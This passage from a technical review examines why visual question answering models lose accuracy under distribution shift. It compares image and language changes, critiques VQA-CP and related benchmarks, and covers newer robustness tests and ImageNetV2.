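| Open Images | VQAv2 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 44.8 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

ViLBERT loses 4.7 points when only the question style changes, 17.7 when the images come from Open Images and 35.9 when they come from VizWiz. The other two models' losses follow the same order. Akula and colleagues conclude that visual shifts matter more than language shifts.

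Sampling error is too small to change that order. If the 2,100 questions are spread evenly over the program's six test sets, each set has about 350, so each score has a margin of error of about ±5 points. ViLBERT's 4.7-point loss from question style could be due to chance, but its losses on unfamiliar images are far too large to be.

The difficulty of the photographs is a bigger problem. A question about a dark or blurred picture can be hard even for a model trained on thousands of such pictures. Akula and colleagues give state-of-the-art scores of 71.0% on VQAv2's test set and 54.7% on VizWiz's. If this 16.3-point difference roughly measures how much harder VizWiz is, difficulty could account for nearly half of ViLBERT's 35.9-point loss. The true share may be higher, because many VizWiz questions have the easily learned answer "unanswerable", which raises the 54.7%.

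The generated questions also differ in quality. On VizWiz photographs, 30% of the VQAv2-style questions were irrelevant, and nearly half of the answers to the relevant ones were wrong. The workers' corrections should have removed most of the bad labels. But a question that one trained network got wrong is probably hard for another, and a model may word a correct answer differently from the worker. With VizWiz-style questions about COCO photographs, the program got 74.8% of the answers right, its best result. Those questions may have been easier, which would make the effect of language look smaller than it is.

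However, the program was about equally accurate on Open Images and VizWiz photographs, while ViLBERT scored 18 points lower on VizWiz. Unlike ViLBERT, the program had trained on VizWiz photographs, so ViLBERT's unfamiliarity with them probably explains part of the gap.

A model trained on VQAv2-style questions about VizWiz photographs would show how large that part is, but Akula and colleagues didn't train one. They did fine-tune ViLBERT on VizWiz itself, and that version lost similar amounts of accuracy on VQAv2 and Open Images photographs. Images are therefore the more likely main cause of the loss between these two datasets, but 35.9 points overestimates the loss caused by unfamiliar images.

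### Restyled images and paraphrased questions

Zhang and colleagues changed the appearance of the same photographs with style transfer, which gives a picture the texture of another, such as a painting, while keeping its objects in place. They copied the original color information back into each restyled picture so that questions about color kept their answers, and checked a small set by hand. They trained a second copy of MAC on the restyled images. The questions and answers stayed the same, so this copy's score shows how much harder the restyled images are.

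| Dataset | Original images | Restyled images | Restyled images, after training on them | Loss from harder images | Loss from mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 54.0 | 41.0 | 49.1 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| GQA | 44.6 | 37.3 | 42.1 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| CLEVR | 95.8 | 45.9 | 90.0 | 5.8 | 44.1 |

On restyled VQAv2 images, MAC lost 13.0 points. Training on restyled images recovered 8.1 points, so the mismatch between training and test images caused that part of the loss. The other 4.9 points remained, presumably because restyling destroys some detail. On CLEVR, the mismatch caused nearly 90% of the loss. CLEVR's images all come from the same rendering software, so training on them doesn't teach a model to handle other textures.

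For questions, Zhang and colleagues used T5, a language model, which they had fine-tuned on pairs of duplicate questions from the website Quora. They tested paraphrased questions, two image styles and both changes together on CLEVR:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased questions | Image style 1 | Image style 2 | Paraphrases and style 1 | Paraphrases and style 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 93.4 | 52.2 | 45.9 | 60.9 | 28.1 | 37.9 |
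| TbD | 99.1 | 52.9 | 55.7 | 70.4 | 36.1 | 42.6 |
| RelNet | 93.7 | 49.6 | 20.5 | 46.2 | 19.1 | 31.6 |
| LXMERT | 94.8 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 40.5 |

On CLEVR, images in style 1 lower accuracy more than paraphrased questions do in three of the four models. Images in style 2 do so only in RelNet. Whether changing the images or the questions matters more therefore depends on which picture the researchers chose as the source of the style.

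The two effects also aren't additive. LXMERT loses 41.4 points from paraphrases and 44.2 from style 1, but only 58.2 from both. Once the images have changed, paraphrasing lowers accuracy by only another 14.0 points, probably because accuracy is already close to what guessing would achieve. Experiments that test wording on unfamiliar images will therefore tend to find a smaller effect than those that use familiar images.

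These figures need some caution. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TbD scores 36.3% on restyled CLEVR images, well below both scores in the table. There is also no score from a model trained on the paraphrased questions to compare against. CLEVR's questions are long chains of conditions about shapes and positions, and an automatic paraphrase can easily drop a condition. A model may then understand the new wording and still be marked wrong.

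Unni, Moraffah and Liu (2023) made similar changes to VQAv2 in *VQA-GEN*. They altered images with noise, blur, simulated weather and four artistic styles. They reworded questions by translating them into French and back, or by having ChatGPT imitate writers such as a professor or a schoolchild. The two kinds of change had nearly equal effects. ViLT, a transformer model, scored 50.2% with altered images, 47.9% with reworded questions and 42.3% with both. MAC scored 36.8%, 37.6% and 32.0% on the same three tests.

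This is weak evidence that images and language matter equally. Unni and colleagues give no score on the unaltered questions for comparison, and they checked the translations of only ten questions. The paper's scores may also contain an error, since four of its in-distribution scores for ViLT are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had reported for a different model, LXMERT.

### Erasing objects and rewording questions

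In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) edited only part of each picture, unlike style transfer, which changes all of it. They used a neural network to erase one kind of object and fill in the background. For their IV-VQA set, they removed objects that have nothing to do with the question, so the answer should stay the same. For a question about the color of a surfboard, for example, they might remove the person beside it.

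The program treated an object as irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer mentioned it or a synonym, such as "biker" for "person". It removed only small objects that barely overlapped the relevant ones, and used only questions on which all annotators agreed. Agarwal and colleagues asked three people to check 4,960 edited examples on which at least one model had changed its answer. All three agreed that the original answer was still right for 91% of them, so flawed edits explain at most a small share of the changes.

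| | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 60.2 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Answers that changed | 17.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Right before the edit, wrong after | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Wrong before the edit, right after | 6.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The simplest model, CNN+LSTM, changed 18% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only about half a point because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. The other two lost less than a point each. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the changed answers as a sign that models rely on irrelevant objects. When the program erased a ball from a sports field, for instance, all three models wrongly switched their answer to tennis. CNN+LSTM's right answers became wrong nearly as often after the smallest removals (7%) as after the largest (8.7%). This is evidence against the alternative explanation that traces of the editing confused the models, because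 larger removals should leave more visible traces and so cause more errors.

In the second set, CV-VQA, the program removes one of the objects to be counted. The correct answer therefore drops by exactly one, but each of the three models failed to make that change in 78% to 81% of cases. A model that always answers "2" would fail every time, so the result is consistent with the models tending to give a common number.

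When Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned SAAA on both real and edited images, its failure rate on counting in similarly edited images fell by about a third, from 78% to 53%, and its accuracy on the original images barely changed. The remaining failures suggest that SAAA can't count reliably, whatever images it trains on.

For questions, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, took one VQAv2 question for each of 40,504 images and had people write three rephrasings with the same answer. Other people checked the results, and the writers redid 1,320 faulty rephrasings. The dataset, VQA-Rephrasings, comes with a consensus score. In a group of *n* wordings, CS(*k*) is the share of all subsets of size *k* in which the model gets every question right:

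CS(*k*) = (number of subsets of size *k* with only right answers) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* wordings out of *n*. If a model gets three of the four wordings right, CS(1) is 3/4, CS(2) is 3/6, CS(3) is 1/4 and CS(4) is 0.

MUTAN, a classifier from 2017, scored 59.1% on the original questions and 46.9% on the rephrasings. Its CS(1) was 56.7% and its CS(4) was 32.8%. These two scores would have been equal if MUTAN had treated all four wordings alike, and CS(4) would have been about 10% if its successes had been independent of one another. Pythia, the model behind the winning entry to the 2018 VQA Challenge, got all four wordings right for 39.5% of the groups. It scored 54.2% on the rephrasings, compared with 65.8% on the VQAv2 validation set as a whole.

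MUTAN's 12-point loss can't come from the images or the answer frequencies, because neither changed. Some of it may come from the scoring, because the ten reference answers were written for the original wording, and a rephrasing can have a different but equally good answer. Some rephrasings may also be harder to understand than the originals. Shah and colleagues didn't train a model on the human rephrasings, so they can't separate these causes. When they trained Pythia on rephrasings that a model generated during training, its score on the human rephrasings rose by only 1.5 points.

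For models of this period, then, rewording a question lowered accuracy far more than erasing an irrelevant object, but rewording may also be a much larger change. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) offers a way to check this for newer models. It compares eight paraphrases and eight small image edits per question, using a network that embeds the image and question together. The paraphrases moved the embedding substantially further than the image edits. Tests that compare "small" edits of each kind may therefore change the question more than the image.

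### Small edits and newer models

Newer general-purpose models are far more accurate, but tiny edits still change their answers. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) applied 27 edits to each image. They shifted it sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, trimmed or padded its edges, shrank it slightly, rotated it by 30 degrees, or printed short text on it. They also had a language model rephrase each question ten ways. Most of their results come from NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about ordinary photographs.

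In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made pictures slightly brighter or darker. They took their questions from M3CoT, a science benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning.

| Model | Edits to each image | Questions with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 sideways shifts | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 sideways shifts | 17% |
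| GPT-4o | 8 sideways shifts | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 changes of exposure | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 changes of exposure | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15 changes of exposure | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 changes of exposure | 62.4% |

The two tests aren't comparable. More edits give an answer more chances to change, and in a long chain of reasoning one different word can lead to a different conclusion. Jung and colleagues set up the open models to always give the same answer to the same input. If the commercial models' answers varied between identical requests, some of their changes would be unrelated to exposure.

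A single edit changes far fewer answers than these totals suggest. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that each image edit changed 7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on average, while 36% of the questions had at least one changed answer across all 27 edits. If the changes had been spread randomly across questions, about 86% would have had at least one, so the changes are concentrated in a minority of questions. Some questions are also vulnerable in more than one model. In Jung and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31 of them.

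Accuracy scores hide most of this instability. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted images by a few pixels about 28,000 times and recorded Qwen3-VL-2B's answers. The shifts made 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points. Larger models weren't steadier. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than Gemma-3-4B (53% compared with 47%), but at least one edit changed its answer on 67% of images, compared with 47% for the smaller model. Among the four models that Jung and colleagues tested, however, the more accurate ones changed their answers less.

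Text printed on an image is a special case. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote phrases such as 'Answer "No"' on images, and for 92% of the images at least one phrase changed GPT-4o's answer. Wani and colleagues tested whether the text or the damage to the picture caused such changes. Text that named an answer changed 19.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, random characters in the same place changed 6.4%, and an empty box changed 4.3%. Most of the effect came from the meaning of the text, so this edit to the image is in effect a change to the language the model receives.

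Rewording the question also changes newer models' answers. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at least one of ten rephrasings changed the answer to 33% of the questions. The 27 image edits changed about as many, so a single rephrasing is probably more likely to change an answer than a single image edit. But a language model can accidentally alter a question's meaning when rephrasing it, while shifting a picture by four pixels almost never alters its content.

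The kind of rewording matters too. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used eight wordings of a question about an object's color. Three open models gave the same result for all eight in 82% of cases on average. InternVL-26B was less stable, and its results for the rewordings matched its result for the original wording only 80% of the time. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models, replacing single words did the least harm. Switching between asking whether a finding is present and whether it is absent changed 25% to 35% of the answers. The distance in embedding space between the original question and its paraphrase only very weakly predicted whether the answer would change.

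*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of pathology models' answers but caused no detectable loss of accuracy. On VQA-Rephrasings, by contrast, new wording lowered MUTAN's accuracy by 12 points. Better language training may have removed much of the systematic loss and left mostly random changes, but the tasks and paraphrases differ too much to be sure.

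These instability tests are weak evidence of how much accuracy a model loses between datasets, because a model can change many answers while its accuracy stays the same. They do show that a correct answer may depend on details irrelevant to the question.

### Whether images or language matter more

Studies have reached conflicting answers to this question, and most of the conflict follows from what they compared:

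| Study | What changed | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Datasets that all use COCO photographs | Questions and answers |
| Akula and colleagues | VQAv2, VizWiz and Open Images photographs; VQAv2 and VizWiz question styles | Images |
| Zhang and colleagues | CLEVR with two image styles and automatic paraphrases | Depends on the style and the model |
| Unni and colleagues | VQAv2 with altered images and reworded questions | About equal |

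All of Chao and colleagues' photographs came from COCO, so they could hardly have found a large effect of images. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism too. Akula and colleagues used VizWiz, whose photographs are among the least like COCO's in any VQA dataset. If they had compared VQAv2 with GQA, the photographs would have been nearly the same, and almost all of the loss would have had to come from the language.

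A benchmark's average also depends on which test sets it includes. In *FRAMES-VQA*, more test sets differ from VQAv2 in their questions than in their photographs, so a model's average drop in accuracy will reflect changes in the questions more than changes in the images, even if blurred photographs lower accuracy more in the test sets that contain them.

The drop in accuracy depends on how large a change is and how sensitive the model is to that kind of change. To show that models are generally more sensitive to changes in images than in language, a study would have to change both by the same amount. There is no agreed unit for comparing the sizes of these changes, since embedding distances for images and text aren't comparable.

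Sensitivity also varies between models. When trained on VQAv2 and tested on GQA, Visual Genome and CLEVR, LXMERT keeps a larger share than MAC of the accuracy it reaches when trained on the target dataset. On VQA Abstract, which differs from VQAv2 mainly in its pictures, MAC keeps 70% and LXMERT 61%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LXMERT's pretraining helps more with unfamiliar questions and that MAC's separate steps for perception and reasoning help more with unfamiliar images. That rests on one dataset pair, but it is another reason to expect studies to reach different answers.

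Sensitivity to image edits and sensitivity to rephrasing may also be partly the same thing. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that when editing the image changes a model's answer, rephrasing the question is more likely to change it too. About three quarters of the statistical dependence between the two disappeared once they took the model's confidence into account. Many answers may change simply because the model is unsure, so that altering either the image or the question is enough. Jung and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, since a model's confidence on the original image hardly predicted whether a change of exposure would alter its answer.

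## Old questions divided into new training and test sets

An accuracy gap can appear even when a test has no new images or questions. Researchers can redivide the questions in an existing dataset between training and test sets. If they divide the questions by answer, a guess that was usually right in training becomes wrong in the test, while the photographs and wording stay familiar. This tests whether answer priors contribute to the gap, with little interference from other causes.

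### How VQA-CP changes the priors

Suppose a dataset has 90 questions that begin "What color is the". The answer to 60 of them is "white" and the answer to the other 30 is "black". There are two ways to hold back a third of them for testing:

| Split | Training answers | Test answers | Score for always answering "white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 "white", 20 "black" | 20 "white", 10 "black" | 67% |
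| By answer | 60 "white" | 30 "black" | 0% |

A model that recognizes colors could do well on both tests if it had learned the answer "black" from other kinds of questions, such as those that begin "What color are the".

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, redivided VQAv2 to make VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They merged the training and validation questions and grouped them by question type, meaning the first few words, and by correct answer. A program then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, until the test set had about a third of the data. No combination of question type and answer therefore appears in both sets. The program gave priority to training groups that shared words with the test groups. As a result, 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common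 training answers cover 96% of the test answers.

A baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scores 32.1% on VQAv2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP. The VQA-CP score is above zero only because annotators sometimes disagree, which earns the training answer partial credit. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, scored 59.7% when trained and tested on VQAv2 and 36.3% when trained and tested on VQA-CP.

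Accuracy can drop like this even if the model recognizes what is in the images equally well in both tests. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, trained UpDown, a model that weighs the objects in an image by their relevance to the question, on VQA-CP. It scored 64.7% on held-out questions from the training distribution and 38.8% on the test set. A model that could answer 39% of the questions from the image and guessed the rest would get about the same scores if 42% of its guesses were right on the held-out questions and none were right on the test set. The whole gap would then come from guessing. A strong prior may also override what the model has correctly recognized, and the two scores aren't enough to separate this effect from the loss of correct guesses.

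### Transformers and CF-VQA

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues ran the same comparison on pretrained transformers. The last row of the table shows CF-VQA, an older kind of model designed to counter language bias.

| Model | VQAv2 | VQA-CP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT, classifier (two versions) | 66.7 and 67.0 | 42.5 and 42.9 | 24.2 and 24.1 |
| ALBEF, classifier, 14 million pretraining images | 70.3 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
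| ALBEF, generative, no pretraining on images and text | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
| ALBEF, generative, 14 million pretraining images | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |
| CF-VQA | 63.5 | 53.6 | 10.0 |

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues printed CF-VQA's two scores in reverse order, with the higher one under VQA-CP. The table above uses the order in the original paper, *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020).

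Pretraining raised generative ALBEF's accuracy by 13.0 points on VQA-CP and 10.7 on VQAv2, narrowing the gap between them by only 2.3 points. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) lists a similar drop for UNITER, another pretrained transformer, from 72.2% on VQAv2 to 46.9% on VQA-CP.

CF-VQA has three branches: one receives the question, one the image, and one both. Niu and colleagues train the branches together. At test time, they calculate each answer's combined score and subtract the score it would get from the question alone. Suppose the question is "Is the dog awake?" and the dog is asleep. The combined scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.6 for "no", but the question alone gives "yes" 1.5 and "no" 0.4. Subtracting leaves 0.5 for "yes" and 1.2 for "no", so the model answers "no".

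Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues conclude that a built-in correction for language bias helps more than a transformer architecture or more pretraining. CF-VQA's scores by answer type cast doubt on this:

| Model and test | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown on VQA-CP | 42.3 | 11.9 | 46.1 | 39.7 |
| CF-VQA (built on UpDown) on VQA-CP | 91.2 | 13.0 | 45.0 | 53.6 |
| CF-VQA (built on UpDown) on VQAv2 | 82.5 | 44.0 | 54.3 | 63.5 |

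Nearly all of CF-VQA's advantage over UpDown comes from yes/no questions. CF-VQA also answers these questions more accurately when the priors change between training and test than when they stay the same, which is hard to explain if it has only stopped guessing. On held-out questions from VQA-CP's training distribution, Niu and colleagues report a yes/no accuracy of either 66% or 76% (some labels in their table appear to be swapped). The subtraction probably pushes the model toward whichever of "yes" and "no" was rarer in training, which is usually the right answer in VQA-CP's test set.

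### Three problems with VQA-CP scores

Teney and colleagues wrote a program that exploits this reversal. It ignores the image and chooses an answer at random, favoring answers that were rare in training for the same question type. If 80% of the training answers are "yes" and 20% are "no", it answers "no" 80% of the time. It scored 83.3% on VQA-CP's yes/no questions and 49.3% on its number questions, outscoring every published method in their comparison on both. On the remaining questions, which have far more possible answers, it scored almost zero.

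Another of their programs takes UpDown's preferred answer, throws it away and gives the second choice. This raised yes/no accuracy from 43.0% to 82.4%.

Most published methods relied on the reversal less explicitly. Some estimated the bias from a question's opening words, which had also determined how VQA-CP was split. Others discouraged any answer that could be predicted from the question alone, which helps when the predictable answer is nearly always wrong.

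The second problem is that VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers chose their settings by looking at test scores. They can then unintentionally pick settings that make a method reverse the priors, because those settings score highest. Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple method that pairs questions with random images during training and penalizes the model for still favoring the answer that was right for the original image. The penalty's weight controls how strongly the model avoids its priors.

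| Penalty weight | VQA-CP test | Held-out VQA-CP training questions | VQAv2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 64.7 | 59.9 |
| 5 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| 12 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

A researcher who looked only at the VQA-CP test would choose a weight of 12. With that weight, the model loses 10.5 points on questions like those in training, but the last column shows a loss of only 2.7.

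The last column illustrates the third problem. To show that a method still worked under ordinary conditions, researchers usually used it to train a new model on VQAv2 and reported that model's score. But this second model learned from more balanced answers, which left the method little to reverse. The usual pair of scores can therefore hide a large loss of accuracy in the model that did well on VQA-CP.

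Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 VQA-CP training questions and testing the same trained copy of a model on both those questions and the test set. They also recommend leaving out yes/no and number questions when judging methods, because guessing rarely works on the others. On those other questions, their penalty method improves accuracy much less, from 44.0% to 46.0% at a weight of 5. CF-VQA scores 45.0%, slightly below the 46.1% published for UpDown but above the 41.7% that Niu and colleagues got when they ran UpDown themselves.

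### Later use of VQA-CP

The criticism changed practice only partly. Niu and colleagues reported held-out scores from the training distribution in a supplement. *Check It Again* (2021) still compares accuracy on VQA-CP with accuracy on VQAv2. *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) objects that favoring a small difference between the two scores rewards methods that sacrifice VQAv2 accuracy, and instead compares each score with the unmodified model's. This comparison shows which methods do worse on VQAv2, but it still doesn't detect losses that disappear on retraining.

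*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) introduced a new benchmark partly because VQA-CP has no validation set and requires retraining models. Agrawal (who also created VQA-CP), Kajić and colleagues agree that methods relying on knowledge of the split made progress look greater than it was.

VQA-CP is still used. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls it and its predecessor the main benchmarks for bias in VQA. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.3% on it with LXMERT, well above the scores Teney and colleagues examined. Such a score is hard to interpret without a held-out score for the same trained model and a breakdown by answer type.

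### Rare and common answers in GQA-OOD

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, object that VQA-CP's artificial shifts don't reflect real-world tendencies. Roses usually are red, and a useful model should know this and still recognize a blue one. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, leaves GQA's training set unchanged and divides only the questions used for validation and testing:

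1. GQA already groups its questions by type and subject, for example questions about objects on walls. Kervadec and colleagues keep only groups with uneven answers. If *pᵢ* is the share of answer *i* among *d* possible answers, a group stays when −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *d* is below 0.9. The value is 1 when all answers are equally common.
2. Within each group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer. The others count as common.

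Suppose 100 questions about the color of roses have the answers "red" (60), "white" (20), "yellow" (15) and "blue" (5). The formula gives 0.77, so the group stays. Each answer occurs 25 times on average, which puts the limit at 30, so only "red" counts as common.

The test set has 1,733 questions with common answers and 1,063 with rare ones. LXMERT scored 57.7% on the common-answer questions and 49.8% on the rare-answer ones, a difference of 7.9 points with a margin of error of about ±4. UpDown scored 49.1% and 42.1%, and a model that received only the question scored 34.8% and 24.0%. When Kervadec and colleagues narrowed the definition of "rare", ordinary models' accuracy on rare-answer questions fell to about 30 points below their overall accuracy.

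Models might do worse on rare answers because rare things are harder to recognize, even if the models don't expect common answers. One model received GQA's own list of the objects in each image instead of having to detect them, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that models fall back on common answers mainly when they are unsure what the image shows. But perfect object labels also remove any extra difficulty in recognizing rare things, so that difficulty could still explain the lower accuracy on rare answers.

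Changing the priors in training is a better test of their effect. Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDown on GQA's balanced training set and on subsets of the original, unbalanced one, which they split into ten parts so that each was similar in size to the balanced set. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with balanced and unbalanced training (60.7% and 59.8%), but balanced training gave higher accuracy on rare answers (45.4% against 41.9%) and on the rarest answers in the comparison (24.6% against 18.3%). The photographs and the program that wrote the questions were the same, so the difference in answer frequencies is the most likely cause. The effect is much smaller than the drops on VQA-CP, as expected, because the priors changed less.

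Methods that had done well on VQA-CP did badly here. RUBi and Learned-Mixin both use a separate estimate of question bias during training, then remove it for testing. A version of Learned-Mixin with an extra penalty had scored 52.0% on VQA-CP, about 12 points above UpDown. On rare answers here, RUBi lowered UpDown's accuracy from 42.1% to 35.7%, and Learned-Mixin lowered it to 32.2%. Both methods lowered its accuracy on common answers even more.

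### Counterexamples in VQA-CE

A model can also take shortcuts that use the image. If a question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture shows a racket, "tennis" is nearly always right. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) searched VQAv2's training set for such rules. It reduced each example to the words in its question, the objects that a detector found in its image, and its answer. A program then looked for combinations of words and objects that occurred about eight times or more and predicted one answer correctly at least 30% of the time.

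It found about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which use both words and objects. The tennis rule was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matched. It failed on a validation question about the sports field in the background of a picture with a racket, because the field was for soccer.

VQA-CE consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every rule that matches gives a wrong answer. At least one rule gives the right answer for another 147,681 questions, which Dancette and colleagues call easy. No rule matches the remaining 3,375.

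| Model | All validation questions | VQA-CE | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules combined into a classifier | 42.3 | 0.0 | 61.1 |
| Question only | 44.1 | 11.6 | 58.6 |
| UpDown | 63.5 | 33.9 | 76.7 |
| ViLBERT | 67.8 | 39.2 | 80.5 |

The models were trained on VQAv2 in the usual way and needed no retraining. Dancette and colleagues interpret the drop of nearly 30 points as evidence that the models rely on shortcuts. The drop is probably due in part to the questions being harder, since a question whose answer no rule can predict is likely to have an unusual answer or scene. Human scores on the same questions would show how much of the drop this explains. The models' agreement with particular rules is more direct evidence of shortcuts. For example, UpDown and ViLBERT gave the answer predicted by one rule about surfing on all 55 validation questions it applied to, although the rule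 was right only 87% of the time.

Methods developed on VQA-CP hardly helped on VQA-CE either. The best of the seven that Dancette and colleagues tested, the random-image method, raised UpDown's score by 0.5 points on VQA-CE, compared with 15.6 on VQA-CP. These methods therefore don't correct a general tendency to use shortcuts.

### Training questions that reappear in the test

VQA-CP measures changed priors only if the model trains on VQA-CP's own training set. *FRAMES-VQA* instead fine-tunes PaliGemma on ordinary VQAv2 and then tests it on VQA-CP. The result is 86.2%, compared with 86.3% on VQAv2's validation set. The sizes of the datasets show that many of the test questions must have been in the training data:

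| Set | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 training | 82,783 | 443,757 |
| VQAv2 validation | 40,504 | 214,354 |
| VQA-CP training | 120,932 | 438,183 |
| VQA-CP test | about 98,000 | 219,928 |

VQA-CP's training and test sets together have 658,111 questions, the same number as VQAv2's training and validation sets, so VQA-CP uses every question from those two sets. Its test set has about 98,000 images, but VQAv2's validation set has only 40,504. At least 57,500 of the test images must therefore come from VQAv2's training set. Each of these images has at least one question, so at least 26% of the test questions come from that training set too. The true share is probably close to 67%, or about 148,000 questions, because the procedure for making VQA-CP did not depend on which VQAv2 set a question came from.

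The 86.2% is therefore not an out-of-distribution score, but memorized answers may not be the main reason it is so high. If PaliGemma scored 95% on questions it had trained on and 86.3% on others, an overlap of two thirds would give about 92% on VQA-CP rather than 86.2%. The two tests seem about equally hard, since PaliGemma scored 54.4% on VQAv2 and 54.3% on VQA-CP before fine-tuning. It probably matters more that VQAv2's training set includes the combinations of question type and answer that VQA-CP removes from training, so even an unseen test question would have a familiar kind of answer. Ten passes through the training data may also have given PaliGemma a small advantage on repeated questions, which the unusual mix of answers in the test cancelled out.

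This affects *FRAMES-VQA*'s averages. The fine-tuned model's mean score on the six near datasets is 75.1%, or 72.8% without VQA-CP. VQA-CE doesn't have this problem, because all its questions come from VQAv2's validation set. PaliGemma scores 71.7% on VQA-CE, 14.6 points below its score on the whole validation set. That drop is about half that of UpDown, an older model.

Pretraining can reintroduce the removed combinations even when researchers fine-tune on the correct VQA-CP training set. *LXMERT* (2019) pretrained its model on data for all COCO training images and all but 5,000 of the validation images. The shared images alone are not a problem, since at least 97% of VQA-CP's test images also appear in its training set. But the pretraining data also included VQAv2 questions and answers, so the released model has already been trained on much of the VQA-CP test set. Dancette and colleagues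 left ViLBERT out of their VQA-CP results because it was pretrained on balanced data. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) pretrained a smaller LXMERT from scratch on each training set, which kept the test questions out but produced a weaker model.

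## Newly collected test sets for the same task

A new split of an old dataset reuses questions that a model may already have trained on. Collecting new images or questions avoids this, but the new test may be harder as well as unfamiliar. Two other scores help to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, though few studies report both. People's accuracy on the old and new tests shows whether the new one is harder for people, and a target-trained reference shows how much a model gains from training on data similar to the new test.

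### Repeating the original procedure

The smallest change is to collect a new test set by following the dataset's original instructions again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for two image classification datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Their new ImageNet test set is called ImageNetV2.

ImageNet's creators had searched Flickr for photographs of each category and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues ran similar searches for photographs from the same period. They showed workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image of a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the object. Workers also judged some of the original images this way.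 For each category, the researchers then sampled ten new images whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the originals, for a total of 10,000 images.

Every model scored lower on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 points:

| Model | Original accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
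| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

With 10,000 images, each new score has a margin of error of about one point, so chance can't explain the drops. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the rankings hardly changed. If researchers had inflated the scores by adjusting their models to the same test images for almost ten years, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out inflation that was about equal for all models.

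The stable rankings also don't show whether the new images were unfamiliar or just harder. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which difficulty alone produces the same pattern. Image difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with skill *s* is right about an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a percentage. Averaged over all images, its accuracy is

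Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If σ is 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, a classifier that scored 80% falls to 68.7%, and one that scored 60% falls to 46.0%. Their order stays the same and the weaker one loses more, even though the new images contain nothing unfamiliar.

The choice of images mattered a great deal. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, using different selection rules. They checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

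| New images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
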